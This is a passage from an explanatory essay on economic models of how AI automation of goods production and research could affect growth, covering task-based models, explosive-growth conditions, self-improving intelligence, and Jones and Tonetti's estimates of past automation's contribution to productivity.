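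In this simulation growth accelerates but capital's share doesn't change, even though economists sometimes look for a rising capital share as an early sign that automation is transforming growth. The case is artificial because automation has to slow down at just the right rate, which Aghion and colleagues call "very much a knife-edge condition". In their model, growth, capital's share or both generally rise.

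The last simulation alternates between 30-year periods in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and 30-year periods in which they take over none. General technology improves by only 0.4% a year throughout. Growth fluctuates within a range of zero to 3%, and capital's share of income rises during automation and falls during the pauses. In year 100, capital's share is fairly high and growth is fairly low, a bit like the United States in the 2010s.

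That resemblance isn't strong evidence for the model, because Aghion and colleagues could get a wide range of outcomes by changing the parameters. But it does show why the data are hard to interpret. A burst of automation looks like an acceleration while it lasts and a pause looks like a plateau, so even thirty years of either would be little help in predicting the next thirty.

### If machines can do everything

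If β actually reaches 100%, labour is no longer a weak link and output is proportional to capital:

Y = A · K

People invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, so capital grows at sA − δ. Adding technical progress at rate g gives the growth rate of output:

g + sA − δ

If A, the amount each machine produces, stays constant, the economy grows at a constant rate that depends on how much people invest. If A keeps rising, people can use the extra output to build more machines, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

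In the example from the tables, A is 1, s is 21% and δ is 5%. Without technical progress, growth is 16% a year. If A improves by 1% a year, growth starts at 17% and reaches about 38% after 70 years, when A has doubled. Technical progress is no faster than before, but it has a much larger effect because it now raises the speed at which machines multiply.

In these results, an economy that automates 1% of its remaining tasks each year grows by 2% a year forever, even though it gets arbitrarily close to full automation, while one that automates the last task grows by 16% or more. Growth therefore depends on whether automation ever finishes, or at least gets ahead of investment, and we can't tell that from a figure like "95% of tasks automated". If AI can't do all the essential tasks, growth can't explode, though Aghion and colleagues still expect it could be faster than today.

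The 16% also depends on assuming that A is 1, which means that a machine produces output equal to its own value every year without human help. Before full automation, the economy produces only 33 cents of output per dollar of capital, even with people working alongside it.

### What sets the pace of automation?

Aghion and colleagues assume a path for β instead of deriving it from what firms and researchers do. They discuss a version in which research drives automation, but conclude that the result would depend on details economists don't know enough about. Other models give reasons for β to stay constant, approach 100% or reach it.

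**New tasks for people.** Some of today's jobs, such as software testing, didn't exist in 1900. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) assumes that researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones for people to do. If new tasks are invented as fast as existing ones are automated, β, the growth rate and capital's share all stay constant.

Prices help keep automation and the creation of new tasks for people in balance. Automation tends to raise productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what the economy produces. This makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks for people more profitable. On this account, a burst of AI automation eventually corrects itself, and growth gets a one-off boost.

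But the correction fails in the model if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, because firms then automate everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) also write in *The Race between Man and Machine* that nothing guarantees that new tasks will appear as fast as machines take over old ones. The correction also depends on people having an advantage in new tasks for some time. They had this advantage over earlier machines because an engineer had to design a new machine for each new task. An AI system that could learn a new job as quickly as a person would remove that advantage, however cheap labour became.

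Korinek and Suh question whether new tasks are really new. They break work down into smaller units, such as recalling a theory or recognising an expression on a student's face. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, is a new job, but people have long defined goals, written drafts, read the results and decided whether to try again. On this view, if AI can do all the small units, it can do any job that combines them. This seems right for an AI that can also do the combining, but is less convincing for one that does each step well and often loses track of the overall task.

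In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu developed an explanation of steady growth that doesn't need new tasks. Automation spreads capital thinner over more tasks, while better machines make up for this. At σ = 0.5, raising β from 50% to 60% leaves capital's multiplier unchanged if machines also become 44% better, and labour's multiplier rises by 56%. Together, the two kinds of progress have the same effect as an increase in the number of workers, which is what Uzawa's theorem requires, although all of the progress is in the machines. Growth can be steady long before machines do nearly everything, so this account fits the twentieth century better than the 500-year simulation does.

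AI's effect on growth depends on which kind of progress it brings. If it mostly improves tasks that machines already do, the boost is small. With σ at 0.5 and labour's share of income at two thirds, even infinitely good machines would raise output by only 50% unless they took over more tasks. If AI mostly takes over new tasks, growth rises with the pace of automation, and capital's share of income also rises unless machines improve fast enough to offset the increase. Steady growth requires the set of tasks not yet automated to keep shrinking by a constant percentage, and the account includes no reason to expect AI to preserve the historical percentage.

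**The complexity of human work.** Korinek and Suh derive how β changes over time from computing power. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. Available computing power grows exponentially, and machines can do every task that needs less computation than the current maximum.

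The outcome then depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If complexity has no upper bound and tasks follow a Pareto distribution, with fewer tasks at higher levels of complexity, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. This would explain the steady-growth case. If complexity has an upper bound, β reaches 100% on a definite date. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses the same scenarios and treats this distribution as the main difference between them.

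Korinek and Suh simulate four cases with σ at 0.5:

| Scenario | What happens to the remaining tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% go each year | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up |
| Baseline AGI | All gone in 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year; wages collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All gone in 5 years | The same, but wages collapse after about 3 years |
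| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail stays | Wages collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. Wages then collapse because a worker can earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same job.

The bout-of-automation scenario is the most useful one for interpreting data. For several years the economy behaves like an AK economy, even though machines still can't do some tasks. Automation has displaced so many workers that labour is no longer scarce, so people work alongside machines for what it would cost to use a machine instead. This happens whenever β exceeds K/(K + L). Labour becomes scarce again only once investment has caught up, and growth then depends on the slower pace of automation. Very fast growth and falling wages would therefore not prove that full automation was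 near.

Korinek and Suh argue that the complexity of human work is bounded because the brain has finite computing capacity. That is a good reason to think that machines could eventually do every cognitive task people now do. The argument doesn't give a date, and it doesn't cover tasks that people keep for legal or cultural reasons. The figures of 20 and 5 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in May 2023, and the model doesn't test it.

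Even if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, growth could rise above 2% for a time. Korinek and Suh note that chip performance has doubled about every two years, while the computing power used for the leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months. Suppose the 1% pace of automation corresponds to computing power doubling every two years. With the same distribution of tasks, doubling every six months would raise the pace of automation to 4% and growth to 8% a year for as long as computing power kept growing that fast. Growth would return to 2% once computing power went back to doubling every two years.

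The 18% growth in the AGI scenarios depends on people investing much more. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, each year a machine that works alone produces half its value in output, and 10% of capital wears out. Full automation makes investing so profitable that people put 56% of output into new capital, up from roughly a quarter. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18%. If they kept investing a quarter, it would be 2.5%. Full automation would still cause a one-off boost and a collapse in wages, but growth would be barely faster than before unless machines kept improving.

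This calibration gives a lower figure than the 16% in the earlier example, which required investing only 21% of output. The difference comes mainly from the share of tasks that machines do today, which Korinek and Suh put at 61% but nobody has measured well. The more tasks machines already do for their one third of income, the more productive they must be in the model, and the faster they would multiply without people.

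Even with full automation and high investment, growth can stop. Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals or land, and give it 10% of income. Extra machines then have diminishing returns again, so capital and output rise to a ceiling and stay there unless technology keeps improving. An AK economy needs machines to replace every scarce input, including labour, which is the largest.

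## What happens if AI automates research?

Research consists of tasks too, and machines have long been taking some of them over. In economics, Aghion and colleagues mention typing papers, fetching material from libraries, analysing data and solving equations; in the natural sciences, they mention sequencing genomes and exploring chemical reactions. They therefore apply their model of automation to the production of ideas. Technical progress, which their models of goods production take as given, now depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do.

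To keep the two effects apart, they first let people produce all the goods. Output is A · L, the stock of ideas times the number of workers, so output per worker grows exactly as fast as ideas do. Machines work only in research, where

new ideas per year = A^φ · R

R is effective research. It combines S researchers and K machines in the same way as the earlier model combined workers and machines. At σ = 0.5,

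R = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/S)

where β is now the share of research tasks that machines do.

### A single round of automation

If machines become plentiful relative to researchers, the term β²/K hardly matters and effective research is S/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 then multiplies effective research by four, as the same increase did for labour in goods production.

If φ is below 1, this gives the economy only a one-off boost, like the overnight doubling of research effort described earlier. Growth quadruples at first, then returns to its old rate once A^(1−φ) is four times what it would otherwise have been. With φ at −2, which roughly fits Jones's US data, 1 − φ is 3, so the stock of ideas ends up about 1.6 times (the cube root of four) as large as it would otherwise have been.

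The next table shows how this happens if ideas start out growing by 2% a year, the number of researchers keeps growing by 6% a year and machines stay plentiful.

| Years after the automation | Growth of ideas per year | Stock of ideas (old path = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 1.33 |
| 25 | 2.4% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.57 |
| Long run | 2% | 1.59 |

Most of the acceleration is over within a decade, and the boost is smaller than the one from automating goods production. In the earlier example, going from 50% to 75% automation of goods production made output per worker about 3.5 times as large, while the same step in research raises it by 59%. Even going from 50% to 99% automation of research would multiply the stock of ideas by only about 14.

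The result depends on both φ and σ. If φ were 1, quadrupling research would permanently quadruple the growth rate. If σ were 1, a single round of automation would also raise the long-run growth rate, as in Zeira's model, but that increase can be small. With φ at −2 and the number of researchers growing in line with the population, automating half of all research tasks would raise the long-run growth rate by a fifth.

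If σ were above 1, research could continue without people, and accumulating machines would generally be enough to cause a Type II explosion, even with no further automation. Machines have been accumulating for two centuries without causing one. Aghion and colleagues treat σ below 1 as the natural case, partly because an explosion would otherwise happen so easily.

### If the automation of research continues

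Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year. The researchers' multiplier then grows at θ / (1 − σ), as the workers' did in goods production. Call this rate g_C, and call the growth rate of the number of researchers g_S. Effective research grows at the sum of the two, so the formula for semi-endogenous growth (with λ at 1) becomes

growth of ideas = (g_C + g_S) / (1 − φ)

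Without automation, g_C is zero and growth ends when the number of researchers stops rising, but automation can keep growth going. At σ = 0.5, θ = 1% and φ = 0.5, a fixed number of researchers would increase the stock of ideas by 4% a year. This would matter a great deal in a world whose population is about to stop growing.

But the formula assumes that researchers never run short of machines, and building machines uses up output. If the population is constant, output and the stock of machines grow only as fast as ideas. That is fast enough if φ is above 0, as in the example Aghion and colleagues give. If φ is −2, ideas would grow only a third as fast as effective research, so machines would become the scarce input and growth would fade out. With the same φ, if population and the number of researchers both grew by 1% a year, ideas would grow by 0.33% a year without automation and by at most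 0.5% with it, however fast machines took over research tasks.

This pessimistic result comes from a model in which research machines get cheaper only as fast as everything else. Computers have got cheaper much faster than that, so the model probably understates what automated research could do. It also shows that the supply of machines can limit research just as the supply of people does.

Aghion and colleagues take the pace of research automation as given. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, finds this incomplete, since better technology presumably makes more automation possible. For some parameter values, making automation depend on technology turns sustained growth into explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti let automation respond to technology in the production of both goods and ideas, but weak links keep growth in their model accelerating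 slowly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds feedback between several research sectors.

### If machines do all the research

Once machines do every research task, researchers are no longer a weak link, and effective research is simply the number of machines:

new ideas per year = K · A^φ

Aghion and colleagues show that automating research leads to a Type II explosion when φ is above 0, even if people still produce all the goods. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas.

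The mathematics is easiest if one pretends that the number of machines always equals the stock of ideas. The equation then has one variable:

new ideas per year = A^(1+φ)

Its solution, starting from a stock of A₀, is

A(t) = 1 / (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(1/φ)

The denominator reaches zero, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite, at

t* = 1 / (φ · A₀^φ)

A₀^φ is the initial growth rate of ideas, so this is the earlier formula for the date of a Type II explosion, with φ as the power k. If ideas initially grow at 2% a year and φ = 0.5, the explosion comes after 100 years. If automation immediately raised that growth rate to 20%, the explosion would come after 10 years.

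In the full model, machines are a separate variable and take time to build. To handle this, Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of capital. With suitable units and no wear and tear, ideas grow at the rate K · A^φ / A and capital grows at the rate A / K, so K cancels and the product is A^φ. Ideas eventually grow faster than capital, so the square of their growth rate exceeds this product and the growth rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). That is enough for an explosion at a finite date, though the time needed to build machines can delay it considerably. If ideas and capital both start at 2% growth, the explosion at φ = 0.5 comes after about 177 years instead of 100.

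The one-variable equation gives constant growth if φ is exactly 0 and declining growth if φ is below 0. Suppose φ is −2 and full automation lifts idea growth to 20% a year. After 25 years, growth is back below 2% and the stock of ideas is 3.3 times its starting level, so the economy has received only a one-off boost even though AI does all the research.

### If machines also produce more of the goods

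The picture changes when machines do a larger share of the ordinary work as well. In their third example, Aghion and colleagues set σ to 1 and write

Y = A^η · K^α · L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^b · S^λ · A^φ

Here α is the share of goods production tasks that machines do, and b is their share of research tasks, both weighted by importance. The exponent η measures how much ideas add to output. When η = 1, the same people and machines can produce 1% more with 1% more ideas. The numbers of workers and researchers stay constant.

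Whether growth explodes depends on

γ = [η / (1 − α)] · [b / (1 − φ)]

The two brackets describe the two halves of a loop. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, output rises, people invest more, and capital eventually rises by η/(1 − α) per cent. If capital rises by 1%, research speeds up, and the stock of ideas eventually rises by b/(1 − φ) per cent. Their product, γ, is the further percentage improvement that a 1% improvement produces after one trip around the loop. If γ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth fades. If γ is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If γ is above 1, each round adds more and a Type II explosion follows, even though people still do some of the work.

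If research is fully automated (b = 1), with η = 1 and φ = −2, then γ is 1 / (3 · (1 − α)), which is above 1 only if α exceeds two thirds. The table lists the threshold for α in other cases, also with η = 1.

| Returns to existing ideas (φ) | Machines do 25% of research | 50% of research | All research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of goods tasks | 0% | none needed |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| −2 | 92% | 83% | 67% |

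Growth explodes if machines do more than the share of goods tasks shown in the table. The last column gives the earlier result for fully automated research, where any φ above 0 is enough to make growth explode, even if people make all the goods.

When σ is 1, α is also capital's share of income, which is now about one third. With α at one third and φ at −2, γ is only 0.5 even if research is completely automated. On these assumptions, capital's share would have to double before growth could explode, and a change that large would be easy to notice.

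The two-thirds threshold depends on the model's assumptions, however, and shouldn't be treated as a forecast. A threshold exists only because σ is assumed to be 1, which doesn't fit past automation. With σ below 1, the remaining human tasks prevent an explosion however few they are. The threshold also depends on ideas making both machines and workers more productive. If ideas improved only workers, η would be 1 − α, which shrinks as machines take over. As long as people did any of the goods production, γ would then be b/(1 − φ), which is at most one third at φ = −2.

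The last step of the published proof of this example is wrong. It combines several powers of A and gives the total exponent as at least γ − 1. The exponents actually add up to η + α + b + φ − 3, which can be negative when γ is above 1. With η = 1, b = 1, φ = −2 and α = 0.7, γ is 1.11 but the sum is −2.3. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. The copy of the chapter on Charles Jones's website marks the step as wrong and links to Trammell's proof and to a second one by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) presents the second proof and calls it elegant.

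The idea is to replace K and A with X = K^(1−α) and Z = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out wear and tear, X grows each year by an amount proportional to Z^p, with p = η/(1 − φ), and Z grows by an amount proportional to X^q, with q = b/(1 − α). The product of p and q is γ. Dividing one equation by the other shows that X eventually moves in proportion to Z^((p+1)/(q+1)). Substituting this into the second equation gives

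yearly increase in Z = constant × Z^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

In an equation of this form, X becomes infinite at a finite date if the exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when pq, and therefore γ, is above 1. Wear and tear doesn't change this condition, because it grows only in proportion to X and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

### If machines do everything

As α approaches 1, γ rises without limit, whatever the value of φ. Trammell infers that fully automating both goods production and research always leads to a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. He thinks this could have been the chapter's main result, though Aghion and colleagues never quite state it.

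It is easy to check for η = 1. Investment each year is proportional to A · K, and the number of new ideas is proportional to K · A^φ. For each new idea, the economy therefore gains machines in proportion to A^(1−φ), so the stock of machines eventually grows in proportion to A^(2−φ). Putting that into the equation for ideas gives

new ideas per year = constant × A²

The φ cancels out. Ideas still get harder to find, but the economy adds machines fast enough to make up for it. A low φ only delays the explosion. In the earlier AK economy, people invest 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If ideas start out growing by 3.6% a year and φ = −2, output becomes infinite after about 23 years.

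Fully automating goods production alone gives a Type I explosion as long as technology keeps improving. Fully automating research alone gives a one-off boost if φ is well below 0. Automating both gives a Type II explosion, since each removes the limit on the other. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research speeds up an economic transformation but may not produce one on its own. Whether growth keeps accelerating therefore depends at least as much on robots and factories as on AI scientists, unless ideas turn out to be much easier to find than they have been.

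### Self-improving intelligence

Many futurists instead imagine that AI will improve itself before it transforms the economy. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Later writers spoke of a technological singularity, often without saying what would become infinite. Aghion and colleagues read Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Ray Kurzweil, who dated the singularity to around 2045, as predicting a Type I.

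Their fourth example divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones. AI improves its own productivity at cognitive tasks according to

yearly improvement = (cognitive productivity)^(1+ω)

This is the one-variable equation again, so if ω is above 0, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Output needn't become infinite too if physical tasks are essential, which Aghion and colleagues think is hardly controversial. Infinite intelligence would then have the same effect as unlimited diagnosis with a fixed amount of nursing. With σ at 0.5 and the two kinds of task equally important, it would double output.

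Superintelligent AI could do more by inventing better ways to do physical work. In the model, physical productivity then improves each year by an amount proportional to

(cognitive productivity)^ξ

times a term for the capital and labour involved. If ξ is above 0, physical progress becomes infinitely fast on the date when intelligence becomes infinite, and Aghion and colleagues conclude that output explodes too. How much physical productivity has improved before that date is another matter. Suppose that ω is 1, ξ is 0.5, the capital and labour involved are constant, and both kinds of productivity start out improving by 2% a year. Intelligence becomes infinite after 50 years. Up to that moment physical productivity has only tripled, compared with doubling if AI had never improved itself. If there is also a physical maximum to how productive such work can be, as Aghion and colleagues allow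 in a footnote, the output explosion never comes.

The self-improvement equation treats improvement as continuous, but in reality each new AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can work on the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so intelligence can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvements are. A Type II explosion requires the generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord gives the example of AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. In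 practice, chip production and AI training couldn't keep speeding up like that.

Without such shrinking, growth can still be faster than exponential, a Type I explosion. The practical difference may be slight. In the continuous equation with ω = 1 and 2% initial growth, AI becomes infinitely capable in year 50. If each generation instead takes exactly one year, AI is about 18 times as capable as at the start by year 50 and a million times as capable by year 57. Physical limits would surely interrupt either process.

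### What is left in the pond

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own examples. One is that φ, or ω for self-improvement, may be too low. Research could have become harder for two reasons, which have different implications for AI.

Benjamin Jones has proposed that scientists carry a growing burden of knowledge, because they have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, and no one can master more than a small part of a field. An AI system that could absorb far more of the literature than any person might escape this burden. The alternative, called fishing out, is that people have already found the easy ideas. AI would be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it "would not change what is in the pond".

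If the burden of knowledge explains much of the past slowdown, φ estimated from human research is too low for AI. If fishing out explains it, the estimate should apply to AI too. Past data on research spending and productivity can't easily separate the two, because both would raise the number of researchers needed per discovery. Fishing out is a strong objection to an explosion driven by research alone, but a weak one to an explosion in a fully automated economy, where φ affects only when the explosion happens.

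### Limits set by natural laws

Some essential activities may improve slowly even if AI does the research. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power generation. The British codebreaking computer Colossus could do about 500,000 operations a second in 1943, and the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight could do 90 million billion in 2016, more than 100 billion times as many. Power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat from fuel they can turn into electricity. A plant that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 27°C can convert at most 66%, and even a very intelligent AI could raise that limit only by changing the temperatures.

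Suppose superintelligent AI made 90% of all tasks infinitely productive and couldn't improve the other 10% at all. At σ = 0.5, output would become 100 times as large, partly because the economy could move all its workers and machines into the remaining tasks. This boost would happen only once, and a Type II explosion would be impossible.

Growth wouldn't necessarily return to 2%, though. If machines could do the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy would be an AK economy, in which output is proportional to capital, and could keep growing by building more machines. If productivity in those tasks also rose somewhat, growth could accelerate. A limit on a power plant's efficiency, for example, doesn't limit how many plants can be built. Natural laws are therefore a stronger argument against infinite output than against decades of very fast growth.

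### The reward for innovation

The last objection is about incentives. Companies pay for research because a successful innovation earns them monopoly profits until something better replaces it. If AI speeds up this replacement, which economists call creative destruction, innovators will have less time to profit, and fewer people will find research worthwhile.

In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues model innovation in two stages. Experience with the current technology leads to a new general-purpose technology, and AI speeds up this stage. Human researchers then have to invent a product that uses it. Growth is

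logarithm of the quality improvement / (1/μ + 1/h)

where μ is the rate at which new technologies arrive and h is the rate at which researchers turn them into products. As μ becomes infinite, Aghion and colleagues write, human research falls to zero and growth stops. AI would then bring growth to an end by being too good at the first stage.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the equations they print. Even if the next technology arrives immediately, the current innovator keeps the monopoly until researchers have developed a product for that technology. In the limit, the reward for research is therefore the same as in the ordinary one-stage model of creative destruction, where people do research. Here is an example in which each innovation raises quality by 20%, the interest rate is 5%, output rises with the square root of the number of production workers, and the whole workforce would make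 0.3 discoveries a year if everyone did research full-time.

| Average wait for a new technology | Workers in research during the second stage | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 53% | 2.5% |
| None | 47% | 2.6% |

Faster AI discourages human research, as Aghion and colleagues argue, but growth still rises because the economy spends less time waiting. With other numbers, the balance could be different. They also note two exceptions to their own result. Machines might take over the second stage too, which would make explosive growth possible again. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody would keep paying for it once no human research was left to use it, unless AI became so cheap that cost no longer mattered.

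AI could also weaken the incentive to innovate by making products easier to copy. Inventors might then keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. Some competition encourages leading firms to innovate to stay ahead, but too much competition or imitation that comes too quickly takes away the reward, so the overall effect is unclear. Trammell adds that copying could also run into bottlenecks, a possibility Aghion and colleagues don't discuss, although they consider bottlenecks to growth at length.

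*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) suggests that AI might change the kind of research firms do. In its model, innovations come from combining existing ideas, and combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but leads to larger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, so under certain conditions firms at first pursue more ambitious research as machines take over more research tasks. Beyond some level of automation, however, rivals displace innovators so quickly that firms prefer small, safe improvements. Growth can still rise because improvements come more often, but if firms retreat from ambitious research fast enough, growth rises at first and then slows.

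## How far do the tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

When σ is below 1, even a few tasks that only people can ever do rule out explosive growth, but growth could still be very fast for decades before those tasks limit it. It therefore matters how much the remaining tasks hold output back and how quickly machines take them over. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate both in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The figures here come from the March 2026 version, in which they warn that the numbers may change. The paper came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November.

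### What infinitely productive AI would be worth

Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP (s no longer stands for the saving rate). At σ = 0.5, output Y depends on the amount of work X done in those tasks and the amount W done in all others:

1/Y = u/X + v/W

where u and v are the weights of the two groups. In this formula each term's part of the total equals that group's share of spending. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so u/X makes up 2% of 1/Y. If software becomes infinitely productive, u/X falls to zero, 1/Y falls by 2%, and output rises by 2%. The same steps for any σ below 1 give

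output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| What becomes infinitely productive | s | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| All but the last 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all labour income pays for cognitive work, meaning tasks someone could do at a computer. A 50% gain in output spread over ten years would add about four percentage points a year to growth during that decade.

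At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about parallel computers. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to work in general: if a quarter of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can become at most four times as fast.

These gains are far smaller than the earlier result that raising β from 90% to 99% could make an economy 92 times richer, because the formula assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over do nothing else afterwards and that nobody invests the additional income. If these workers all moved into the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, perfect AI for cognitive work would raise output by 48% instead of 19% at σ = 0.3. Once the capital stock had grown in proportion, output would be 2.7 times its old level. This is still a one-off boost, and its size depends on how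 well displaced workers can do the remaining jobs, such as whether accountants can become competent electricians.

Weak links also mean that a failure can reduce output far more than an improvement raises it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) reports two results from Jones and Tonetti. If tasks worth 1% of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%. If the same tasks become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%, though it would recover as people found ways around the problem. The 68% figure fits σ = 0.2; at σ = 0.3 the loss would be 39%. Neely's example of such a failure is from November 2026, when Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed and delayed more than 1,000 flights. The asymmetry between gains and losses is a reason to be cautious about handing essential tasks to AI that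 is usually but not always right.

### How much of past growth came from automation

The formula shows what happens when machines become perfect at a fixed set of tasks. Predicting growth also requires knowing how fast that set expands, and Jones and Tonetti use historical evidence to study this.

In their model either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm therefore automates a task at the moment when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. If machines improve by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people, a task costs half as much by machine as by hand 20 years after the switch. This leads to

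TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people, in percentage points a year. The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks and everything else, such as better products.

In US private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. These figures alone can't determine both the baseline and the machines' lead. Jones and Tonetti find the baseline from labour's multiplier, which grew by 2.3% a year if all other improvements to labour are included. Automation should have contributed θ/(1 − σ) of that growth, where θ is again the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With θ at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, this contribution is 2.4% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. Practically all TFP growth must then come from the machines, which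 requires a lead of about 3.6 points.

A baseline near zero seems plausible because the statistics already exclude the effect of longer schooling. To use Jones and Tonetti's example, a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms instead automated tasks that used little labour, the estimate of the machines' lead would be too high.

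The value of θ is the least reliable part. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 tasks that were essential to an industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. The estimates for private business average 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

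Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and in their January version they described it as the weak link in their results. It is rough. For example, the printed instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated the task, evidently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

They use these numbers to estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they already did. As those tasks got cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and further improvements in machines would have had hardly any effect on output. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

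For individual industries, Jones and Tonetti mostly freeze automation in 1987, which leaves less time for the losses to add up. The lost share is 57% for motor vehicles, 50% each for retail trade and software, and 20% for computers. For agriculture, the lost share is only 28% even though they freeze automation in 1950, partly because capital's share there is so high.

The robustness table for private business shows how much depends on the two doubtful inputs:

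| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline progress per year (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead (at least) | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The last column is more worrying, because the machines' lead almost vanishes if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. Jones and Tonetti leave the lost growth blank in that case, but with a lead of 0.1 points their formula gives a minimum loss of no more than about 3%. These figures are all lower bounds, so the true loss could be larger, but the method could no longer show that automation mattered.

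The answer also depends on what counts as automation. Automation contributed nothing to TFP growth if it means only the moment of switching from a worker to a machine, but it contributed most of that growth if it includes all later improvement of machines at tasks they took over after 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half. The 87% is best read as an estimate of how badly the economy would have fared with 1950's division of labour between people and machines, given ChatGPT's dates.

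### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend a constant share of output on it, so automating the production of goods also speeds up the search for ideas. New ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better at theirs. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. The simulations assume that φ is −2, λ is 1, σ is 0.3 and the population grows by 1% a year.

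One calibration assumes that AI continues the historical pattern, with machines keeping the lead of 3.6 points a year they had in private business. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer and electronics industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year.

| | Business calibration | Computer calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start, around 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
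| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040 (2% trend = 1) | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| Income in 2060 (2% trend = 1) | 1.13 | infinite, unless people keep some tasks |

According to the paper's introduction, growth in the business calibration reaches 2.5% by 2075, but the paper's income figures suggest this happens closer to 2060. Either way, the acceleration is so slow that economists would struggle to find it in the data.

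Part of the rise in growth from 2.0% to 2.5% may not come from AI or automation. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti have to include an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year, which they assume slowly fades. Once the drag is gone, that alone would add about 0.6 points to growth, more than the entire rise.

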